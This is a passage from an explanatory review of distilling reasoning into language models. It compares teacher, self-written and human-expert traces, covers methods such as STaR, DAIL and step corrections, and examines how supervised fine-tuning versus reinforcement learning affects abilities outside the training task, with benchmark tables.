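The A* teacher solved 98–99% of the puzzles. Students that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of search traces and ordinary solutions never caught up with the teacher, and stayed close to the original model's accuracy. Training for longer, using twenty times as many traces and changing their format made little difference. The A* student failed almost completely when it trained on traces alone. Traces from an almost perfect teacher therefore made the student worse than the original model,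 though this was a very small model that had to switch from writing moves to writing out searches.

The largest students overtook the teacher that takes back bad moves, and for A* the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew. The original student's failure to match the first teacher must therefore be at least partly due to its limited capacity. That teacher also had a checker that the student lacked, as with the hidden knowledge in the four-lemma example, but the larger students had no checker either.

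Gai and colleagues also prove that such a gap is sometimes unavoidable. Their example is the task of deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. A search procedure can solve this by repeatedly checking whether a single street exists, and each check is trivial. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve every case if the length of its trace grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. (The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture about what shallow circuits can compute.) The theorem doesn't apply to traces long enough to write out the search, so it is mainly a warning about teachers that leave most of their search out.

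The effect was milder in a real language model. Qwen3-1.7B wrote many solutions to each problem and repeatedly combined them into new ones. This procedure, which served as the teacher, used 85 calls per problem and raised the model's accuracy on competition problems from about 31% to 43.6%. A copy of the model trained to do all this in a single call reached about 36%, so it got less than half of the teacher's improvement. A student with 4 billion parameters did better than the teacher.

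### Capacity, knowledge and skipped steps

Capacity also limits how many steps a student can do without writing them down. Gai and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to evaluate. The training solutions showed only the first few steps and then the answer, so the student had to do the remaining steps silently. Its accuracy jumped when the solutions showed 19 steps instead of 18. With at most one step missing, it did as well as a version that a checker corrected after every step.

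A larger teacher can skip more steps. In one example from Li, Yue and colleagues, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480. The large teacher wrote 128 = 2⁷ immediately, while the small one divided by 2 seven times. This could be why the smallest students learned slightly more from the small teacher.

Skipped steps can't explain why long traces hurt the same students, because long traces leave out less. The students seem to have trouble managing the trace. In one example, a student trained on long traces kept repeating the same thoughts and never stopped. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) say that weaker students struggle with a strong reasoner's overly complex traces and gain little from its overly compact solutions. They first train the student to solve problems internally, and only then to write out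 its reasoning. This two-stage training did significantly better on hard mathematics benchmarks than training in a single stage.

A student's earlier training matters as well as its number of parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has had extra training in mathematics, showed a much smaller gap between training on long and short traces than the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues conclude that small students lack knowledge of the subject. That is plausible, but a mathematics model has also been trained on many more worked solutions, so the teachers' way of writing may simply have been closer to its earlier training data.

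The experiment by Huang and colleagues is still the best evidence that style alone can do harm. The student's programming score roughly halved after it imitated GPT-OSS-120B but rose when the student wrote the connecting phrases itself. Length alone explains the least. It didn't distinguish good teachers from bad ones in Du and colleagues' experiment, and choosing the longest trace for each problem gave no consistent benefit in the 55-pair study.

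### What changed after 2023

In an influential early study of imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other abilities, the models had hardly improved, except on tasks that the training data covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and the team concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying models.

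Later work has shown that imitation can raise accuracy on hard problems, where answers get no credit for merely sounding right. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on fewer than 920 examples, and it did better than both the base model and models trained from that base with reinforcement learning alone. Jin and colleagues used 5,000 traces to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on recent physics olympiads from 3.58 to 9.76, ahead of a 30-billion-parameter model that can win a silver medal at the International Physics Olympiad. DeepSeek's distilled models are another well-known success.

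The main difference is probably in what the students imitate. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave conclusions or brief explanations, while the newer traces show how to reach an answer. Style is also harder to separate from ability in these traces. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens training had changed the most were mainly words like "wait", "But" and "Let". Hu and colleagues found that their student also used more such connecting words, and that it more often tried several approaches and kept track of its own thinking. A borrowed phrase in a chat answer only changes the tone, while "wait" in a reasoning trace can lead the student to check a step and find a mistake, if it is able to do the check.

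The 55-pair study supports the advice to improve the underlying model. Qwen3-14B scored 54.1% with its worst teacher, higher than Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-3B scored with their best teachers.

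## Experiments that compare self-written traces with those of teachers and human experts

A student can also write its own training data. Nobody then has to find a suitable teacher, and the traces are already in the student's style. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The student writes several attempts at each training problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and discards the attempts that got them wrong.
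3. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the remaining attempts.
4. The trained student attempts the problems again, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the student makes four attempts at 97 × 102. Two multiply everything out and reach 9,894, one makes an addition error, and one uses the bad shortcut and gets 9,994. Training on the two correct attempts makes careful multiplication more likely, without anyone having to write a solution.

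Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this loop in *STaR*. When the model got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer, asked it to write reasoning that leads there, and added the result to the training data, a step they called rationalization. The loop improved performance on both symbolic and everyday reasoning, but only for models that already did better than chance. It did not work for GPT-2 even on arithmetic.

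Self-written traces stay close to the student's own policy even after filtering for correct answers. If the student solves a problem with probability p, filtering removes the incorrect traces and multiplies the probability of each correct one by 1/p. The KL divergence of the filtered traces from the student's policy is therefore log(1/p), however long the traces are. For p = 25%, that is about 1.4 nats per trace. By comparison, a teacher that diverges from the student by an average of only 0.1 nats per token reaches 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. Matching the filtered traces therefore requires a much smaller change to the student, which probably limits both the damage and the gain.

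### Self-written traces against a stronger teacher's

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, compared the two sources while trying to make reasoning models write less. Their model first wrote a trace for each of 1,000 problems. They then gave a related model without long reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, more and more of each trace until it could answer correctly, and trained the reasoning model on just that much. In one test they replaced the student's own traces with those of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. These are the scores, in percent, on two competitions with 30 problems each:

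| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| Own traces, shortened | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces in the same procedure | 43.3 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary SFT on traces from an outside source | 46.6 | 50.0 |

The student solved two more problems on AIME and eight more on HMMT when trained on its own traces than when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. But these scores are very noisy. In the main results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose starting scores match this student's, Fan and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts per problem. There, the student trained on its own shortened traces scored 32.7% on HMMT, compared with 53.3% here. Training also lowered the AIME score whoever wrote the traces, although some loss is unsurprising when the aim is shorter answers.

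The main results also include three students that their developers had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. All three did better with ordinary SFT on the outside traces than with their own shortened ones. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 57.2% over five mathematics tests with the outside traces and 50.9% with its own, compared with 51.6% before training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking did better with its own traces, averaging 56.4% compared with 51.4% with the outside ones, but it had averaged 59.3% before training. The outside traces seem to have come from DeepSeek-R1 too, which would mean that the three students that gained from them had already been trained on that style. Shortening puts the self-written traces at a disadvantage in this comparison, but the results don't support a general rule that a student's own traces are better.

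For a student that already reasons well, the main advantage of training on its own traces may be that it does little harm. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on its own unaided solutions, its scores hardly changed. In Huang and colleagues' programming experiment, Qwen3-8B's score also hardly changed after training on its own traces, while imitating the teacher halved it. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports better coding after training on reasoning in the style of the student's model family instead of a teacher's, but the results come from single training runs and vary widely between checkpoints.

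### Does closeness matter more than correctness?

Base models have more to gain. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained three small ones on solutions to problems from the MATH training set. The solutions came from people, from the student itself, or from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from each model and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They also trained students on solutions with wrong answers, which developers normally throw away. These are the best scores during training on 500 test problems, in percent:

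| Solutions used for training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 53 |
| None, but four examples in the prompt | 17 | 19 | 35 |
| Human-written | 17 | 19 | 56 |
| Student's own, right answers | 19 | 23 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT, right answers | 23 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrong answers | 19 | 23 | 53 |

Gemma and Llama did no better after training on the human solutions than with four examples in the prompt. Gemma-2-2B did slightly better with its own solutions, although it had correct ones for only 1,295 of the 7,500 problems, and better still with the larger model's solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B was already good at these problems, and its performance changed little with any of the data.

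Even when trained on the wrong-answer solutions, Gemma and Llama did at least as well as when trained on the human ones. The difference was larger on grade-school word problems, where Llama scored 39% after training on human solutions and 59% after training on wrong-answer ones. Chandra and colleagues conclude that closeness to the student's own distribution can matter at least as much as correctness. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the larger model's.

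Some of this may come from choosing the best checkpoint by its test score. Averaged over all checkpoints, Llama scored 17% on MATH with human solutions and 15% with wrong-answer ones. A solution can also be mostly right even if its final answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six.

A further experiment shows how much correctness matters when style stays the same. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct ones:

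| Share of flawed solutions | Loss at the start of training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8% |

The loss barely changed, but the score fell by almost two-thirds, ending below the untrained model's 12%. Correct answers also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must make an exact target number from three or four given ones. The three students scored 34–38% after training on solutions that reached the target, and 16–21% after training on solutions that missed it. So closeness may help explain why human solutions did badly, but it doesn't compensate for incorrect mathematics.

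### Human experts

The human solutions in MATH are short and polished. To rule this out as the explanation, Du and colleagues asked their former competition contestants to write down their thinking in great detail. The first version explained far more than a textbook would. The next two added the exploratory phrases and special cases, and for the fourth the team rearranged the steps into the order a person might discover them.

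All four failed. Here are the results for the student, Qwen2.5-32B, on 256 competition problems. The last column counts a problem as solved if the most common answer among 64 attempts is right.

| Source of the traces | Number | Average tokens | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, QwQ examples in the prompt | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Humans, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
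| Humans, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model that saw QwQ examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, right answers | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

After training on the human traces, the student performed about as well as it had when prompted with examples, so the traces failed to help more than they clearly harmed it. Training on QwQ's traces still worked far better, and those with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones.

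Du and colleagues explain the result partly by style. Several people wrote the solutions, each in a different way, and 50 examples may be too few for a student to find what they have in common. A model writes much more uniformly. The edited versions support this explanation. In one of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct tidied up the human text, and the score roughly doubled. But the edited traces still did only about half as well as QwQ's, so inconsistent style can't be the whole explanation.

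They also suggest that people write a solution after they have solved the problem. This reconstruction often puts a conclusion before the steps that led to it. The fourth version was meant to fix this but didn't, perhaps because the writers already knew the answer when they rearranged the steps. Someone who adds a "But wait..." later already knows how to resolve the difficulty it raises, whereas QwQ was still working out the solution as it wrote.

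The phrases themselves seem to matter little. Du and colleagues deleted the ten most common ones, such as "but wait", from QwQ's traces, and a student trained on the edited traces still scored 18.7%. Kim and colleagues found that a model got worse when they penalized such words during reinforcement learning. The results are compatible because deleting "but wait" from a finished trace doesn't remove the check that follows it, whereas a model that avoids the phrase may also skip the check.

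QwQ also has an advantage as a teacher because it comes from the same model family as the student. Nobody has shown how the human traces would compare with those of an equally good reasoning model from an unrelated family.

There are fewer comparisons outside mathematics. Chandra and colleagues ran one on short Python exercises, using 354 training examples and 200 test tasks. The solutions were crowd-sourced and not necessarily written by experts.

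| Student | Human-written | Human, paraphrased by a model | Model-written, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 46% | 47% |

Paraphrasing recovered most of the difference for two of the three students. It also helped in mathematics, where Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% for the student trained on the larger model's own solutions. This suggests that people's solutions contain something valuable that students learn less well from the original wording. It's less clear that paraphrasing helps by bringing the solutions closer to the student's own writing, because the paraphrased mathematics solutions were only slightly more predictable for the base model, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 3.87 instead of 4.00. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase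 also adds a standard line stating the final answer, which may help a student produce answers that the grading program can read.

*Weasel* (2026) describes a style mismatch when a reasoning model that operates websites trains on traces from another model or from annotators. Training became unstable, and the model sometimes ended up performing worse than when it started.

### What the student's own traces leave out

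If imitating experts is so unreliable, one might prefer to train only on the student's own successes. The first problem with this is that the student needs some successes. The chance of getting at least one correct trace from k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | With 8 attempts | With 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
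| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

The training data therefore consists mostly of problems the student can already solve fairly often. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, even with 64 attempts at each problem, Gemma-2-2B found a correct answer to 17% of the MATH training problems and Llama-3.1-8B to 47%. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of the groups of attempts contained no correct one when training began.

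The filter also keeps traces in which the student reached the right answer by wrong steps. It discards a trace that uses a bad shortcut for 97 × 102, but the same shortcut gives the correct answer for 98 × 102, so that trace goes into the training data and makes the student more likely to use the shortcut.

This happens with real traces too. One problem that Chandra and colleagues discuss is to count the four-course programs that can be chosen from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. Gemma-2-27B-IT correctly counted three programs with both mathematics courses, then counted the same three twice more under other descriptions and added 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The answer is 9, but the six programs it missed contain only one mathematics course. The team read ten correct-answer solutions from each of two models and found wrong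 reasoning in four of Gemma's and two of Qwen-14B's. The samples are tiny, but a wrong method in even a tenth of the data would be worrying.

The problem gets worse when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess passes the filter half the time, even if the reasoning that comes with it is bad. Zelikman and colleagues described this as a limitation of STaR and left open how to remove the bad reasoning.

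Repeating the loop can also narrow the range of methods the student uses. Suppose a student uses method A for half its attempts and method B for the other half, and that A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. After filtering, 60% of the traces use A. If the student learns these proportions but not which problems suit which method, A's share grows to 88% after five rounds. The student then makes very few attempts with B, even on problems that only B can solve. Methods can also disappear by chance. A method that appears in 2% of correct traces has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and it may never return in later rounds.

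Reinforcement learning on the final answer also favors what already works, and Mendes and colleagues measured a large effect of this on small mazes. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 13.5% of attempts and solved 96% of the mazes at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per attempt to 43.5% but cut the share of mazes it solved at least once to 48%. The trained model solved about half of the mazes nearly every time and never solved the rest. Unlike reinforcement learning, filtered self-training doesn't penalize wrong attempts, so it may narrow the student's range more slowly.

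### Rewriting expert solutions in the student's words

One compromise between self-written and expert traces is to give the student the expert's solution and ask it to write the reasoning itself.

STaR's rationalization is the version that requires the least supervision, only the final answer. Mendes and colleagues tried it on their 417 competition problems, and the student performed worse than the untrained model, as it did after imitating the human solutions directly. They argue that giving the model the answer to a hard problem isn't enough for it to construct a valid solution.

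The paper's own method, DAIL, gives the model a full expert solution. A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read the human solutions to each problem and wrote a new one, with instructions to derive everything from scratch and never mention the human solutions. The new traces were about four times as long as the originals. This didn't work well with reasoning models, because the copy kept citing the solution and stopped checking its work. For those models, the student proposes each token without seeing the solution, and the copy replaces only tokens to which it assigns a probability below 80%.

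Rewriting fills in the steps that the expert skipped, but a model that knows the expected answer can write unjustified steps that lead to it. For example, a student who knows the answer to 97 × 102 might write "10,000 − 3 × 2 − 100 = 9,894, subtracting 100 because the numbers are near 100". This reaches the right answer, but the same method gives 9,890 for 95 × 102 instead of 9,690. Mendes and colleagues call such steps rationalization shortcuts. In one of their examples, the model ignored the irrational part of a result to reach the expected answer. Ordinary SFT on the rewritten traces gave very high scores on the training problems and worse scores on new ones.

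To discourage the shortcuts, Mendes and colleagues use a second copy of the model that sees only a list of the numbers in the expert's solution and the final answer. This copy is especially likely to jump from one result to the next. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward those of the copy with the full solution and, with a much smaller weight, away from those of the copy with the list. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 other problems for comparison:

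| Test | Attempts | Untrained | DAIL | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 128 | 51.7% | 63.3% | 41.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 1 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| BeyondAIME | 128 | 41.0% | 46.0% | 27.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 1 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 128 | 33.5% | 37.8% | 27.8% |

The rewritten solutions helped the student solve more problems at least occasionally, but did not make it more likely to solve a problem on a given attempt. This is useful if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. It also suggests combining the rewritten solutions with self-training or reinforcement learning, which can learn from a problem that the student solves only once in 128 attempts.

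The AIME figures may overstate the gain. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time, and a student would score higher just by varying its answers more. BeyondAIME doesn't limit its answers to this range, but the gain on it was only five problems out of 100.

A student must already have some ability in order to benefit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, did not improve on BeyondAIME with 128 attempts, and its single-attempt score fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. Results outside mathematics are mixed. DAIL raised the single-attempt score on the mazes from 13.5% to 20.6%. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,529 examples with expert answers and grading criteria left the total score at 0.16. The score for awareness of context rose from 0 to 0.09, while instruction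 following fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

*Weasel* keeps the expert's actions on a website but has the student write its own reason for each one. The student sees the action before it writes the reason, so it may invent a reason to fit.

### How much should the student see?

Showing the model too much can do harm, as it did when Kim and colleagues' student trained on solutions that it had written with a full solution in view. They also varied what the model saw, using 100 problems that it found difficult:

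| What the model saw | Correct | Average tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 183 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 160 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning before the write-up | 98% | 1,873 | 9 |

When given only the write-up, the model still explored and expressed doubt almost as much as when it worked alone, but it was right far more often. Human experts usually supply only a write-up, so their solutions may be safer as hints than a teacher's complete reasoning. However, Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the traces from the second row, and long exploratory traces can also contain rationalization shortcuts.

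Yang and colleagues reduce the expert's contribution to a single step:

1. The student attempts a problem and fails.
2. The same model compares the attempt with a reference solution, step by step, and looks for the first mistake.
3. It writes one new step to replace the mistake.
4. The student trains on its own attempt up to the mistake, followed by the new step.

Most of the training text is therefore the student's own work, and the correction addresses a mistake the student made. In more than 60% of the failed attempts, the first mistake came after the fiftieth step, so starting again from an expert's solution would throw away a lot of correct work. To avoid leaking the final answer, the team discards any new step that contains it.

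Yang and colleagues tested the corrections before any training, on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model solved 29 of them at least once when it continued from its original mistake, and 80 when it continued from the corrected step. It solved only 47 with corrections written without a reference solution, so most of the benefit depended on the expert's solution. With corrections from a larger model that had the reference solution, it solved 101.

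They also compared corrections with ordinary hints, on 176 problems that the model could not solve in 16 attempts with a hint. The model solved 11 when it continued from just before the mistake with the hint, 18 when it continued from the correction, and 25 when it used both. Choosing problems that the model had already failed with hints makes the comparison somewhat unfair to hints. Across all 4,048 problems used to build the training set, the corrections led to a right answer at least once for only 1,076, and only 4.3% of the continuations succeeded.

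Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the corrections and then with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench by nearly 14 points, past that of the larger gpt-oss-20b. Part of the gain came from the reinforcement learning, but Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning worked far better after training on the corrections than from other starting points. The model must be able to find its own mistake by comparing two solutions, which is easier than solving the problem but still requires some understanding of the expert's argument.

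## What imitation does to abilities outside the training task

Most of the experiments so far tested students only on the subject they had trained in, so they can't show whether other abilities were damaged. In 2025, four research groups reported that SFT causes much more of this damage than reinforcement learning. According to a 2026 reply, much of the loss disappears with longer training.

### Changing the rules after training

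Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks and then changed the rules. The first is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model finds its way through a city. It gave compass directions during training, but had to use "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules. These are the scores under the changed rules, in percent:

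| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

A navigation score of 1.3% is probably lower than random guessing would give. A student that kept writing "northeast" despite the new rules would score about this low, so SFT may have taught it a habit that overrides the prompt without destroying its ability to navigate. The reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already been through some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to get answers in a usable format.

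### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public reasoning models. Gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

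Public models differ in many ways, so the team also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and another learned by reinforcement learning on the final answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
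| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics and science, but the imitator did worse on the other four tests. The HaluEval result in the last row needs some caution, because the test asks yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed would get about half right. The imitator's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave an answer the grading program could read.

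### Why reinforcement learning might preserve more

Many policies can solve the same task, and some are much closer to the student's starting policy than others. Suppose a student solves a problem with method A in 40% of its attempts, method B in 10% and method C in 0.1%, and fails in the rest. If training on its own successes keeps the three methods in proportion, the student ends up using A 79.8% of the time, B 20% and C 0.2%. If it instead learns to imitate a teacher that always uses C, it ends up using C 100% of the time. Either way, the student now solves the problem every time, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.7 after training on its own successes and 6.9 after imitation.

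Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which isn't true of a real network. Imitation doesn't favor policies close to the starting model, because it trains the student to match the teacher, however different the teacher is.

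Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged. SFT lowered it, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on older tasks.

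To find out what predicts forgetting, the team took a small network that recognized handwritten digits and items of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. The network now had to answer with any even digit when shown an even number, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The KL divergence between the old and new policies on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method the team used. The best measure of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

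Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains the student on its own text and penalizes its wrong answers, and either difference could affect how well it retains other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry questions. A student that learned only from its own correct answers, with no penalties, retained about as much of its other abilities as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding penalties for wrong answers to off-policy training didn't help. Retention therefore seems to depend on whether the student learns from its own text.

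### Self-written data can go stale

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data. They trained Llama and Qwen models, all previously trained to follow instructions, on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) and the number puzzle Countdown. The teacher for SFT was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team then measured the average change on the other tasks, along with competition mathematics and two tests of safety. These are the changes for the two larger students, in percentage points, where a negative loss means a small improvement:

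| Student and trained task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
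| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't explain the difference. Removing it changed little, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

SFT on the student's own correct answers also damaged its other abilities. In general-knowledge training, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when trained on answers it had written before training began, and 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers. The distribution of the student's own correct answers is close to its starting policy, so training must have moved the student past that distribution, perhaps because it memorized the particular texts. Cutting the learning rate (the size of each training step) tenfold reduced the forgetting, but the student then gained less on the trained task. Piskorz and colleagues had likewise found that step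 size mattered more than whose text the student trained on.

Having the student write new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly solved the problem. Two Qwen students trained this way were at least as accurate as those trained with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on text from a reinforcement learning run also caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself. Imitation can therefore be fairly harmless when the teacher started out as a copy of the student.

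SFT can weaken a student's old abilities even though it minimizes forward KL, which favors students that cover everything the teacher does. Chen and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL using simple bell curves. When the student was a single curve that had to move from an old task to a new one, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old task. When the student had one curve for its old abilities and another near the new task, reverse KL moved the second curve and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL took some probability away from the first. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the student already did. Di and colleagues give a related account in their theory of learning from several teachers, one of which is the starting policy.

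In some of the measured losses, the model may still have the ability but no longer use it. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, which seems too complete a drop to be explained by lost knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have forgotten.

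### Losses that longer training reverses

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* challenges the idea that these losses are a built-in limit of SFT. The team started with the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, they too found large gains in mathematics and losses in areas such as following instructions. They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 steps. These are averages over three runs, in percent except for the last column:

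| Training steps | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming | Science | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

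The last column suggests why the scores dip. After 20 steps the student had learned to write at great length but not to reach a conclusion, and many of its answers must have hit the 32,768-token limit. Later it checked its work more effectively and stopped sooner. Forgotten knowledge may therefore explain little of the early losses.

Longer training doesn't explain every difference from Huan and colleagues' results. After one epoch, the student's HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 76.0%, but in their experiment it fell to 2.3%. The two teams probably prompted the model or read its answers differently.

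Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%, both after 640 steps. Training too aggressively can also hurt performance. With a doubled, constant learning rate, the programming score reached 51.3% after 320 steps but fell to 30.9% by step 1,280, below where it started.

The team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems, and the student's scores again fell before recovering. They went from 37.5% to 29.8% and then to 56.9% in programming, from 41.8% to 36.5% and then to 57.9% in science, and from 64.2% to 38.1% and then to 66.0% in instruction following. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a teacher from the student's own family. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the student started at 61.8% and finished at 74.4% with Qwen3-32B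 as its teacher, but at only 63.6% with DeepSeek-R1.

Imitating a larger model's reasoning about a number puzzle can improve a model's performance in other subjects. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on Qwen3-32B's long traces for Countdown raised its MATH500 score from 77.8% to 91.5%, and its science and programming scores also rose. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT on a larger model's answers to the same puzzle had lowered the student models' scores on other tasks by 24 to 36 points. A narrow training task evidently doesn't have to cause broad damage, but the two experiments used different student models, traces and training lengths, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

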